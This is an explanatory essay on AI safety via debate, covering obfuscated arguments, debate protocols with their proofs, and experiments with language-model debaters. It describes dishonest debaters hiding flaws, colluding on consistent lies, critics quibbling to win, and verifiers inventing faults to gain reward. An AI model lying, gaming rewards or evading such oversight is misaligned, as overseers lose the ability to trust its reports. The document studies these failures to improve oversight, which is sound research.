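In the complexity class MA, Merlin has unlimited computing power and gives Arthur a single written proof of polynomial length. Arthur has polynomial time and can choose at random what to check. A problem is in MA if Merlin can convince Arthur with high probability when the answer is yes, and has only a small chance of fooling him when it is no. MA is like NP with random checking allowed. In a debate, the full argument corresponds to Merlin's proof, and the debaters' search for a flaw corresponds to Arthur's check. If the argument is too long for the debaters to work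 through, and could fail because of one error that sampling would easily miss, their failure to find a flaw gives the judge little evidence that the argument is sound.

Barnes and Christiano still accept that debate may let people verify arguments too large for them to understand unaided. But they argue that these arguments may have to be small compared with the computation used in training, and they believe that many important decisions have no justification that small.

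The reason is that an expert may have good grounds for a conclusion but no argument for it in which a layperson could verify every step. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients, for example, may be right to be 90% confident in a diagnosis that she can't justify this way. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably confident in far more conclusions than they can argue for in this way, and they expect the same of AI systems that have learned from large amounts of data. Such a system may know that a plan is dangerous and still be unable to find the error in an argument that the plan is safe, if the argument has little in common with how the system thinks about the problem.

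### Two replies

In the discussion under Barnes and Christiano's post, one reader proposed that the honest debater, instead of hunting for the flaw, could argue that its opponent's argument is obfuscated, meaning that nobody could be expected to find a flaw in it even if there were one. This is a good reply when the honest debater can explain its suspicion, as with RSA-2048, where it can point to the known difficulty of factoring. It is much weaker when the suspicion comes from experience. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may feel that a certain way of setting up a problem always gets messy, but the judge has no way to check that feeling. The liar can also say exactly the same about an honest argument.

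Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance, in language the judge can understand, and read each other's. During the debate they would quote short passages. If the honest debater quoted a step that has no support, the liar would have to produce the supporting text or lose. This removes much of the liar's advantage in effort, because the liar has to write every step that the honest debater has to read. A reply in the thread said that the method works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice. But it works only for arguments short enough to write out in full, which is the MA limit again.

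### The critic's choice of target

The attacking debater also has an advantage, because whoever makes an argument has to defend all of it, while the critic can choose which part to attack. The 2018 discussion of Irving and colleagues' proposal includes an example in which both debaters have equal resources. Alice divides her time evenly among her points. Bob picks half of them, spends twice as long on each, and then attacks the one where Alice turns out to have been most overconfident.

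This should help debate by making careless lies hard to defend, but it can hurt honest speakers just as much. Suppose Alice supports her answer with ten independent points and is 90% sure of each. If claims she is 90% sure of are true 90% of the time, then on average one of the ten will be false, and there is a 65% chance that at least one is. Bob can win by finding a false point, even if the others are enough to support her answer. The commenter concluded that debate would work against answers that rest on several weak lines of evidence. Alice could reply that she reasoned as well as anyone could have in the time available, but the judge would then need a standard of good reasoning to hold her to. Another participant in the discussion was "relatively optimistic" that some mechanism could fix the problem.

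The critic's ability to concentrate on a few points does not cancel the liar's advantage. It helps when the argument has few points, or when the critic has some idea which are weak. If an argument has 1,000 steps that all look equally sound and exactly one is false, a critic that puts all its effort into five of them has a one in 200 chance of examining the false one. Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie therefore seems to depend on the structure of the argument. A short case built on a few shaky claims is easier to attack than a long chain of individually plausible steps, whether or not its author is honest.

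### Where the problem stands in 2026

Irving, now chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution to this problem". He expects that it could affect debate and any other method in which AI systems help to supervise other AI systems beyond the point where people can check the results. One such method is amplification, in which a person delegates parts of a question to copies of a model. He thought there was "a pretty good shot" that developers would run into the problem.

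He also gave a reason why experiments with current models might not reveal it. He said that when models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays and the exchange breaks down after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours and make hundreds of points. If he is right, a good result in a two-turn debate is weak evidence about debaters who can sustain a thousand-step argument.

In October 2026, Li and colleagues described this problem as the major obstacle that theoretical work on debate has faced, and as the reason earlier protocols fail for equally powerful debaters with limited computation. Theorists have since designed protocols to avoid it, but these have guarantees only for restricted classes of problems, such as those that debaters can break down so that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the answer.

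## The reply that better debate rules can protect the honest side

An obfuscated argument works because recursive debate lets Alice split a claim into pieces that neither debater can evaluate, and then requires Bob to name the false one. A developer can change these rules, and theorists have proposed three protocols that do, each with a proof of how much computation the honest side needs. The proofs cover different questions, and not all of them require the debaters to be equally capable.

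### Making the liar write everything down

Doubly-efficient debate starts from a question that some procedure would settle in T steps. Some steps are mechanical, and others call for a human judgement, such as whether a study has an obvious flaw. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step. Bob reads the record and points to a step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The method is called doubly-efficient because the honest debater and the judge both have limited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later applied the same single-step check to logic gates, but with all-powerful debaters.

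*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves that, for a procedure of T steps, the honest side needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. For a procedure of a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest side needs about 20 million steps, times a constant.

For the questions this protocol covers, lying is provably harder than refuting a lie. Even unlimited computing power doesn't help the dishonest side, because a false answer has to rest on a false step somewhere in the record, and no amount of computation will make that step true. The honest side therefore doesn't need to match its opponent's computing power. It needs only a little more than the task itself requires.

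People disagree about judgement calls, so the proof also covers questions that different people answer differently. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice has to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. When she drops a study, she states how likely a person is to find a clear flaw in it, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at that one study. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%, and Bob wins if it isn't.

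If Bob does not object, a random draw decides how the debate continues, with a 75% chance that it treats the study as flawed. Each debater supplies a random number for the draw, so neither controls it. This also deals with the coin tosses that Irving and colleagues left as an open problem in 2018, because Alice can't report a thousand heads in a row if Bob contributes to every toss.

Small errors about human judgement can add up over a long procedure. The proof therefore assumes that if the probability of every judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K². Even when K is 1, the rules as published in 2023 require millions of judgements to settle one disputed step, although a version that the researchers verified with the proof checker Lean uses different constants.

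The main drawback is the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large change to a program. Under the rule, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. Similarly, if a claim rests on 99 subclaims, each of those on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, the argument has 970,299 statements at the lowest level. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate could settle such a case with a single human judgement, but the debaters would still have to work through the whole argument.

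The guarantee therefore covers questions whose answers a very patient person could check by reading a complete written argument of feasible length. Alice can supply the answer, and even the plan for finding it, as long as she can also write out the justification. The guarantee doesn't help the doctor whose diagnosis rests on thousands of past patients, because she has no such argument to write. It also assumes that both debaters can predict human judgement very accurately at every step, which the paper concedes may overestimate AI systems.

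### Asking for odds instead of the flaw

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion and changes Bob's job. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, and a reviewer can say so even if neither the reviewer nor the programmer can say where they are.

Alice, the prover, splits the claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high, too low or about right, and the debate moves to that subclaim. She wins points from Bob if his figures in the next round disagree with his earlier figure in the direction she named, and loses points to him if they disagree in the other direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new figures.

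Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess, and would be wrong nine times out of ten. Here he can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the main claim is false.

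Alice must now dispute one of these figures. If she says a subclaim's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If she says 90% is too high, the signs reverse and the average is still zero. With q subclaims, Bob's figure for a true subclaim is off by only 1/q. If she hides the flaw again among q further subclaims, his figures for those will be off by at most 1/q², or one percentage point when q is 10.

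But if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not, she picks the false subclaim, says that 90% is too high and gains 0.9. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the proof needs "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant". In the theory, both debaters can call on the same set of functions, which corresponds to two copies of one model. Irving expects the guarantee to fail if Alice is a stronger model, or just a very different one. Prover-estimator debate therefore depends on equal capability in the sense of shared knowledge, whereas doubly-efficient debate does not.

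### Why honest arguments have to be stable

Bob can give exactly the same odds when Alice is telling the truth. Suppose the main claim and all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob says that the main claim is false because one subclaim is false, but that he can't tell which. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only ten percentage points on each subclaim. With a hundred subclaims, he would be off by only one percentage point on each. Alice can score only on these small errors, which may not make up for what she loses on the main claim. Rules that protect an honest Bob when Alice hides a flaw will therefore fail an honest Alice, unless her argument would still hold with a few mistakes in it.

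Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim changes with probability at most ρε. An argument with a small ρ tolerates errors well. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. If a claim needs support from a majority of a large number of studies, and two thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so when Bob's story finally breaks down, an honest Alice recovers more than she has lost.

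The theorem has two halves. Completeness is the guarantee for an honest Alice. If she can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, then over d rounds she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is. Soundness is the guarantee for an honest Bob. For any strategy that Alice adopts, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward, over all the questions she might face, to

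Pr[Alice's answer is correct] / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Wrong answers therefore lower Alice's reward, apart from a margin η that Bob can shrink by computing more. Stability determines only which true claims an honest Alice can defend. Soundness does not depend on it, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by choosing a fragile argument.

### What "comparable" computation means

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's computational effort as comparable to Alice's. The theorem puts his size at

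O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²).

Here q is the number of subclaims in each split, n is the length of the question in bits, d is the number of rounds, and η is the margin by which Alice's reward may exceed its target. The O omits a constant factor. Size is the number of elementary operations in Bob's strategy. Each operation may call Alice's strategy once, so the formula measures how many times more computation Bob may need than Alice.

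The factor q · 2^(3q) is 128 when each claim splits into two subclaims and about ten billion when each splits into ten. It grows so fast because Bob has to track a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and there are 2^q combinations. The theorem treats q as a fixed number, and q has to be very small for "comparable" to have its ordinary meaning.

But stability usually comes from having many pieces of evidence. Suppose a claim needs the support of a majority of nine papers and has the support of six. Then ρ is 3, because two of the six would have to be wrong for the claim to lose its majority. With q equal to 9, the factor q · 2^(3q) is about 1.2 billion. Suppose also that the debate has three rounds, the question is 1,000 bits long, and the developer wants a guarantee that Alice will answer at least 95% of questions correctly at equilibrium. The full bound is then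 about 7 × 10^20 operations, ignoring the constant. The tree has only 729 statements at the bottom, so checking all of them would take far fewer operations. The theorem guarantees a saving in computation only for much deeper trees in which ρ is far smaller than q.

This is an upper limit, and a real Bob might need far less. But the proof shows only that a Bob of this size exists, not that training can find him. It constructs him by starting from uniform guesses and adjusting them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the true answers. Nobody could run that construction, because it needs the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain.

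These figures come from the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrected the June 2025 original. In the original, as Brown-Cohen and Irving described it, Bob could make his estimate for a subclaim conditional on the earlier ones being true. Under the corrected rules, he has to defend the subclaim's marginal probability, its overall chance of being true, in the next round.

To see why this matters, suppose that exactly one of two subclaims is false and nobody knows which. The marginal probability that the second is true is 50%, but the probability given that the first is true is zero. Suppose a random draw from Bob's own odds marks the first as true. If he then has to defend zero for the second, Alice can say "too low", and she will be right half the time and lose nothing when she is wrong. If he has to defend 50%, she gains nothing on average.

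### Rejecting arguments that hang on one subclaim

Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol in October 2026. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. Bob checks how sensitive the main claim is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random and the debate moves to it. After d levels, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

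Bob's random choice works well when a lie needs many smaller lies to support it, as in the earlier example of 99 published papers. Suppose Alice's claim is false and the same pattern repeats on three levels. The table gives Bob's chance of picking a false answer when Alice tells as few lies as possible.

| What Alice's claim needs | What she says | False answers she needs | Bob's chance on one level | Bob's chance on all three |
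|---|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of the papers | 66 support it | 17 | 17 in 66, about 26% | about 1 in 58 |
| A majority of the papers | 50 support it | 1 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All of the papers | 99 support it | 1 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

The protocol measures sensitivity using fractional block sensitivity, which theorists use to study how many parts of an untrusted proof a verifier has to check. A set of Alice's answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would change the main answer. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, keeping the total as small as possible while ensuring that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. That total is the fractional block sensitivity. When 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about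 3.9. When only 50 papers support the claim, each of the 50 is a sensitive block on its own and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

Bob then picks one subclaim, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's main claim is false, her false answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would change the main answer. The block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, the limit the rules set. Bob therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, and does so at all d levels with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

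This ρ is the same quantity as in prover-estimator debate, and the two protocols cover the same questions, but they need very different amounts of computation. With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob exposes a lie about once in every 4³ = 64 debates, while a search of the whole tree would have to cover 99³ = 970,299 statements. An honest Alice wins every debate, so a single loss shows that she lied. For the tree of nine papers, where the bound for prover-estimator debate was 7 × 10^20 operations, 80 of these short debates would catch a lie with 95% probability. However, each debate ends with one human judgement, whereas in doubly-efficient debate the number of judgements does not grow with the argument.

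Bob has to understand how the main claim depends on Alice's answers, but he never has to work out whether any of them is true. It also doesn't matter how capable Alice is, because she has to commit to her answers before he makes his random choice. Even if she knows where the flaw is and he has no idea, his chance of finding it is still at least 1/ρ^d. The protocol therefore protects an honest Bob who is much weaker than Alice, provided that he can follow the structure of the argument and the developer can run the debate enough times. An honest Alice still has to know the answers to her subclaims. In the tree with 99 papers on each level, she has to answer 297 subclaims in each debate.

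### Two kinds of equilibrium

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy in their protocol, meaning that a player does best to be honest whatever the other player does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy knowing that the other will choose the best reply to it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who moves second can always win, but neither player has a dominant strategy because no single move wins against everything.

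Bob is the second player in prover-estimator debate. He has a good reply to any dishonest strategy of Alice's, but it may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. If she changes the way she lies, his old estimates may no longer protect him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to update Bob several times for every update to Alice. In the October protocol, Bob can use the same strategy whatever Alice does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training much more stable.

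The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is also an average over questions. At equilibrium, Alice is honest on all but a small fraction of them, but the exceptions could be the questions where a lie would do the most damage. The October protocol gives Bob the same minimum chance of catching a lie on every question.

### Why new rules alone cannot do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can catch the liar with substantially fewer checks if it treats human judgement as a black box. In such a protocol, the debaters and the judge can ask or predict what a person would conclude about a question, but cannot examine how the person reaches the conclusion. If every split in an argument with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, such a protocol must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d times to give the right verdict with probability 1 − ε. With three levels and 90%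 reliability, the minimum is 52 times for ρ = 4, and 100,000 times if each level resembles the case of 50 papers out of 99.

A method with few consultations must leave most of the argument unexamined, so it will rarely check some group of statements at the bottom of the tree that would change the main answer if they were false. The method can hardly determine whether those statements are true. The proof holds even if an honest Bob and the judge work as a team, see the whole tree and exchange any messages they like with Alice. It does assume that the statements at the bottom are all different, since otherwise one check could settle many of them.

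Li and colleagues' own protocol needs resources within a modest factor of this limit, so better rules of the same kind would help little. They suggest two ways around the limit. A protocol might make more use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which theirs hardly uses. Or it might look inside the black box, as the strongest results about interactive proofs do for ordinary computer programs. For human judgement, that would mean something like reading the code that people run on, which Li and colleagues think is implausible.

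In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two AI systems with equal abilities, one of which is truthful. They propose instead that a single AI system prove its answer to a verifier who spot-checks the human judgements behind it. Their objection applies better to the 2018 game than to doubly-efficient debate or the October protocol, in which the honest side can win against a far stronger liar.

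Chen and colleagues' main results apply when the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of those judgements were wrong. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can work for every computation, because the verifier has to check every judgement if the outcome depends on all of them being right. Chen and colleagues consider the restriction natural because people make mistakes, so an answer that a few mistakes would overturn is of little use, and because a developer can often add robustness by rephrasing a question or asking several people. Their method also requires a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas debaters can build the argument as they go. Removing the second debater thus removes the need for equal capability, but the method can't handle arguments that a few wrong judgements would overturn.

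### The true claims that these rules reject

Both protocols for stable arguments reject some true claims. If an argument needs every step to be correct, its ρ is as large as the number of steps, so long mathematical proofs fail. A truthful report that exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim also fails, even if both debaters know it is correct. Li and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that one should be suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step and would fail if a single judgement were wrong.

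This is reasonable for a literature review, but many safety claims have the fragile form. A program has no backdoor only if every function is clean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a coder could supply enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts each individual test. That should help with ordinary bugs, but less with a backdoor that opens only for one particular input, since all the tests could miss it.

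Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose requiring debaters to supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. They hope that the relevant problems divide neatly into those that need exact reasoning and those that rest on a large body of uncertain evidence, but they call this hope optimistic.

Alice can sometimes rebuild a fragile argument as a stable one. If she has enough independent pieces of evidence for each subclaim, she can rely on what the majority of them support, so that a few errors don't change the result. The protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that all use the same faulty data should count as one piece of evidence, and a judge who counts them as ten may accept a false claim. Stability itself affects only the protocol's usefulness, but when Alice achieves it this way, safety depends on the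 evidence being independent.

A stable argument has to exist, and Alice also has to know the answers to its subclaims. Irving noted in the discussion under the 2025 post that mathematicians can rewrite a problem so that it has a great deal of redundant evidence, but Alice may not know the answers to the new subclaims.

Barnes praised the proof in the same discussion, but she did not think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious the problem is, and Irving agreed. She thought the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020, where the problem was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, not just to reject both.

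One of her two grounds for hope is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. She suspects the honest debaters in her physics experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thinks counterexamples are easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any examples of translation.

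The other is a protocol that can recognise when the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians, for example, can quickly see whether a lemma in a long proof about primality tests is sound, but not where the two-step argument about RSA-2048 goes wrong. None of the three protocols makes this distinction. The two protocols that rely on stability would treat the long proof as fragile, even though the debaters understand it well.

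Nobody has measured how many important questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who also took part in the discussion, suggested a test in which the debaters can see a textbook proof but the judge cannot. The debaters would argue over whether the textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

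### A test with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, ran what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. The prover and the estimator started from the same one-billion-parameter Llama weights and then trained separately. They debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge at the end of each debate. The estimator learned from every batch of debates, and the prover from every fifth batch.

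Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's reward stayed mostly below zero, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. In a sample debate between the three-billion-parameter models, the prover's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator assigned almost everything a probability near 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

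Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their claim that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and not merely from the size of their models. Their prover barely changed during training, so their results can't show how the rules would change a prover that did learn. Their estimator couldn't judge simple statements about a text, which makes it far from the one in the theorem, whose estimates Alice cannot tell apart from the truth. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts, whereas under the protocol its reward is the exact opposite of the prover's.

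Guan and Hou do not think the result refutes the theory. They list the small models and shallow debates among the study's limitations. They also did not test debates with a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment does not show whether asking for odds protects an honest debater from an obfuscated argument.

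## The objection that training does not make debaters equally good in both roles

Better rules can guarantee that the honest debater has a good strategy, but the debater still has to learn it in training. Critics of the equal-capability defense object that self-play gives both debaters the same weights but does not necessarily make them equally good at their different roles.

### One model with two jobs

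A model trained far more to write solutions than to review them may write lies that a copy of itself misses. Equal training in both roles may not prevent this, because one role may be harder to learn or have a noisier reward.

In the self-play experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver and the critic had about equal practice. To track their progress, the researchers matched each version of one role against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The solver improved for about the first 40% of training, but the critic for only about the first 25%. The critic's accuracy in the separate training with correct verdicts suggests that in self-play it did not use all of its ability to find faults.

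Sharing weights between the two roles may be part of the problem. Kenton and colleagues note that the roles may interfere with each other's learning, but that separate weights would double the memory needed. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable.

Training rewarded the critic for winning, which is not quite the same as being right. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It had learned to point out real gaps in the reasoning, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem.

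### Speaking first or second

Two equally skilled debaters can still have unequal chances of winning if one of them speaks last. Irving and colleagues pointed out that a developer can measure this advantage, but the remedies they suggested have drawbacks. Simultaneous statements may make the game noisier and harder to learn, and a second debate with the order reversed gives the judge twice as much to read.

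Their third remedy is to give the disadvantaged debater extra points. In Go, the second player receives 6.5 points, called komi, to make up for moving second. To do the same in a debate, the judge would have to score both debaters instead of only picking a winner, and Irving and colleagues did not know how to ask people for such scores.

A developer could get a score of this kind by running the judge eight times and counting the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did. If the second of two identical debaters averaged five votes out of eight, the developer could add one vote to the first debater's total and subtract one from the second's.

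These remedies make the contest fair to the debaters but do not make the verdicts accurate. Tennis players have equal chances in a match because they take turns serving, but the server still tends to win each game. Similarly, if writing a flawed argument is easier than catching the flaw, two copies that swap roles will win equally often, but the judge will still accept too many flawed arguments.

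### Better on one side of a question

A model may also argue better for one answer than for another. Most experiments count a debater as lying if it defends the wrong answer, even if it believes that answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer may defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one. They tested whether models argue better for answers they believe.

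The researchers began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question to four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) several times and in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently. Every pair of models then debated every question, with three statements of about 200 words from each side. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

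When the debaters spoke simultaneously and each argued both sides, all four models had higher Elo ratings when defending their own view than when opposing it. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge picked the same side of each question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. If the judge shared the debaters' moral views, a model arguing for its own view would also be arguing for the judge's. The results therefore don't show whether models argue better for views they hold or just win more often because the judge favors those views.

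Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which the models took turns. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, two per question, and each model spoke first in one of the two. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than the half or so expected if order made no difference.

The last word may be only part of the explanation. The opening speaker chose its side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with that model's own view. Models often switched to the side the described judge would like, leaving the second speaker with the side the opener believed. The actual judge had no such personality, so when it shared a view with both models, the second speaker would often have had the more persuasive side as well as the last word.

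Finally, Carro and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5, to compare individual arguments that the same debater had made for and against its own view. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the debater's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest an analogy with human lying, which is demanding and often involves longer, more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether it applies to AI.

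These results are mixed for the honest side. An advantage from belief helps the correct answer only when the model's beliefs are true, and otherwise helps the wrong one. Speaking second helps honest and dishonest critics equally. The ratings of individual arguments are concerning, because a judge who rewards clarity and evidence might favour a debater that doesn't believe its own case.

### The feared training cycle

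Irving and colleagues describe how training could go in circles. Both debaters learn to be honest and, along the way, to point out flaws. Once they are honest, they forget how to point out flaws, or at least lies. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

Lying becomes the better strategy again once a lie is more likely to win than an honest answer. Suppose honest answers win half of all debates, and a lie wins whenever the critic misses it. Lying is then a bad strategy against a critic that catches 90% of lies, but a good one if the critic gets worse and catches only 40%. The new lies give the critic practice, so it may recover. If the developer stops training before it does, the model will still lie and the critic will often miss its lies.

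Board games give some reason for hope, because programs became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi through self-play. The first version of AlphaGo trained against a pool of its earlier versions, which can help keep a player from forgetting how to beat old strategies. Later versions trained without the pool, an approach that Irving and colleagues say is not guaranteed to work.

Both Go players do nearly the same job, and every game gives them practice at attack and defence, whereas a debate between two honest debaters gives neither any practice at catching lies. Self-play's success at Go is therefore good evidence that it can build a skill from nothing, but weak evidence that it will preserve a skill the players have stopped using.

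Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling when they matched versions of the solver and critic from different points in training. However, those versions were only about 5% of the training run apart, and even at its best the solver got about a quarter of new problems wrong, so the critic always had plenty of real mistakes to find. The experiment never reached the stage where mistakes become rare, which is when the feared cycle would start.

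### What debaters can learn from verdicts alone

Theorists usually assume that the debaters know how the judge will rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, Alice answers a series of questions, Bob argues against each answer, and both see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. They know the set of possible judges, but not which one they face. The measure of success is how few wrong answers Alice gives.

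One example shows how a critic with the wrong goal can ruin this process. Alice answers the same yes-or-no question in every round and can support her answer with one of two arguments. If she uses the good argument, the judge announces the true answer whatever Bob says, but if she uses the bad one, the judge repeats Bob's answer. Alice keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and drops any that loses.

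Now suppose Bob always agrees with Alice. There is a one-in-four chance that Alice starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, in which case she wins every round with a wrong answer. Over 1,000 rounds, she gives at least 250 wrong answers on average.

If Bob's goal is to minimise his losses in the worst case, he has no reason to do better, because an Alice who already knew the good argument would beat him whatever strategy he used. Lechner and colleagues propose that he should instead minimise his regret, which counts only the debates he lost but could have won. To do that, he has to contradict Alice, who soon finds the right combination and gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average.

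In another example, debaters who minimise regret can be wrong in half of the rounds, while debaters who cooperate are wrong at most once. Alice knows the answer to most of the questions, but she can't avoid losing half of the debates about them because she has to guess which argument the judge will accept. Since her worst case is already losing half the time, she can also get another, easy question wrong half the time without making her worst case any worse.

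Both failures depend on worst-case goals. Training that rewarded every win would give Bob a reason to contradict Alice, and Alice a reason to correct her answer to the easy question. The examples therefore show that the debaters' goals need to be defined carefully, but they are only weak evidence that ordinary self-play would fail. Cooperation also has a serious drawback. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but objected that the two could then collude on lies that sound consistent.

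Lechner and colleagues also calculate exactly how many mistakes cooperating debaters make in the worst case with the best non-random strategy. For some sets of possible judges this number has no limit, so even perfect cooperation can't guarantee that the debaters will stop making mistakes.

Mistaken verdicts make learning much harder. In one example, 100 wrong verdicts over 1,000 rounds lead to at least 150 wrong answers on average, even if the debaters cooperate. The ratio of wrong answers to wrong verdicts can be far higher in harder problems. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each answer, the learner's error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong labels, but debaters' error rate may never get that close to the rate of wrong verdicts.

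### Writing an answer, recognising a flaw and stating it

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues developed a way to compare these three skills. A model writes two answers to the same question, and the researchers choose between them. Choosing at random measures how well the model writes answers. Choosing the answer that the model rates as less likely to contain a flaw measures how well it recognises flaws. Asking the model to criticise both answers, then choosing the one with the less serious valid criticism, measures how well it states flaws.

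The gap between recognising and stating flaws in summaries also appeared on a type of logic puzzle, but reading comprehension, like addition, showed the reverse. More encouragingly for debate, larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were generally better at criticising their own answers, so their skill at criticism kept pace with their skill at writing answers. These models had learned only by imitating human examples, and reinforcement learning might change the balance between the two skills.

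*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports figures for much newer models on programming and logic problems. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, and were right 76% to 91% of the time when they judged whether an answer was correct. The higher figures for judging are not clear evidence of an advantage for the critic, because a critic that approves every answer will be right 70% of the time if 70% of the answers are correct. Only accuracy above that level reflects skill at finding faults. When the critics were wrong, they had mostly approved a bad answer rather than invented a fault, especially on the logic problems.

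The gap between solving and checking also failed to predict where debate would help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that all five pairings of debaters and judges had this gap, but debate improved the verdicts in only three. In those three, the critic classified answers better than the unaided judge, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. A critic that matches the writer may therefore be of little use if it can't tell the judge anything the judge would not have noticed.

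### Training the critic

Proponents can answer that developers can measure gaps between the roles and train them away. The best evidence comes from mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model that wrote a proof and checked it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first. Mathematicians gave proofs a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the training rewarded the verifier more the closer its scores were to theirs. A verifier could therefore get a high reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. To prevent this, they trained a "meta-verifier", again on experts' ratings, to check whether the faults were real, and made the verifier's reward depend on this check as well as on its scores. The meta-verifier's average rating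 of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the reward, some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not the faults are real.

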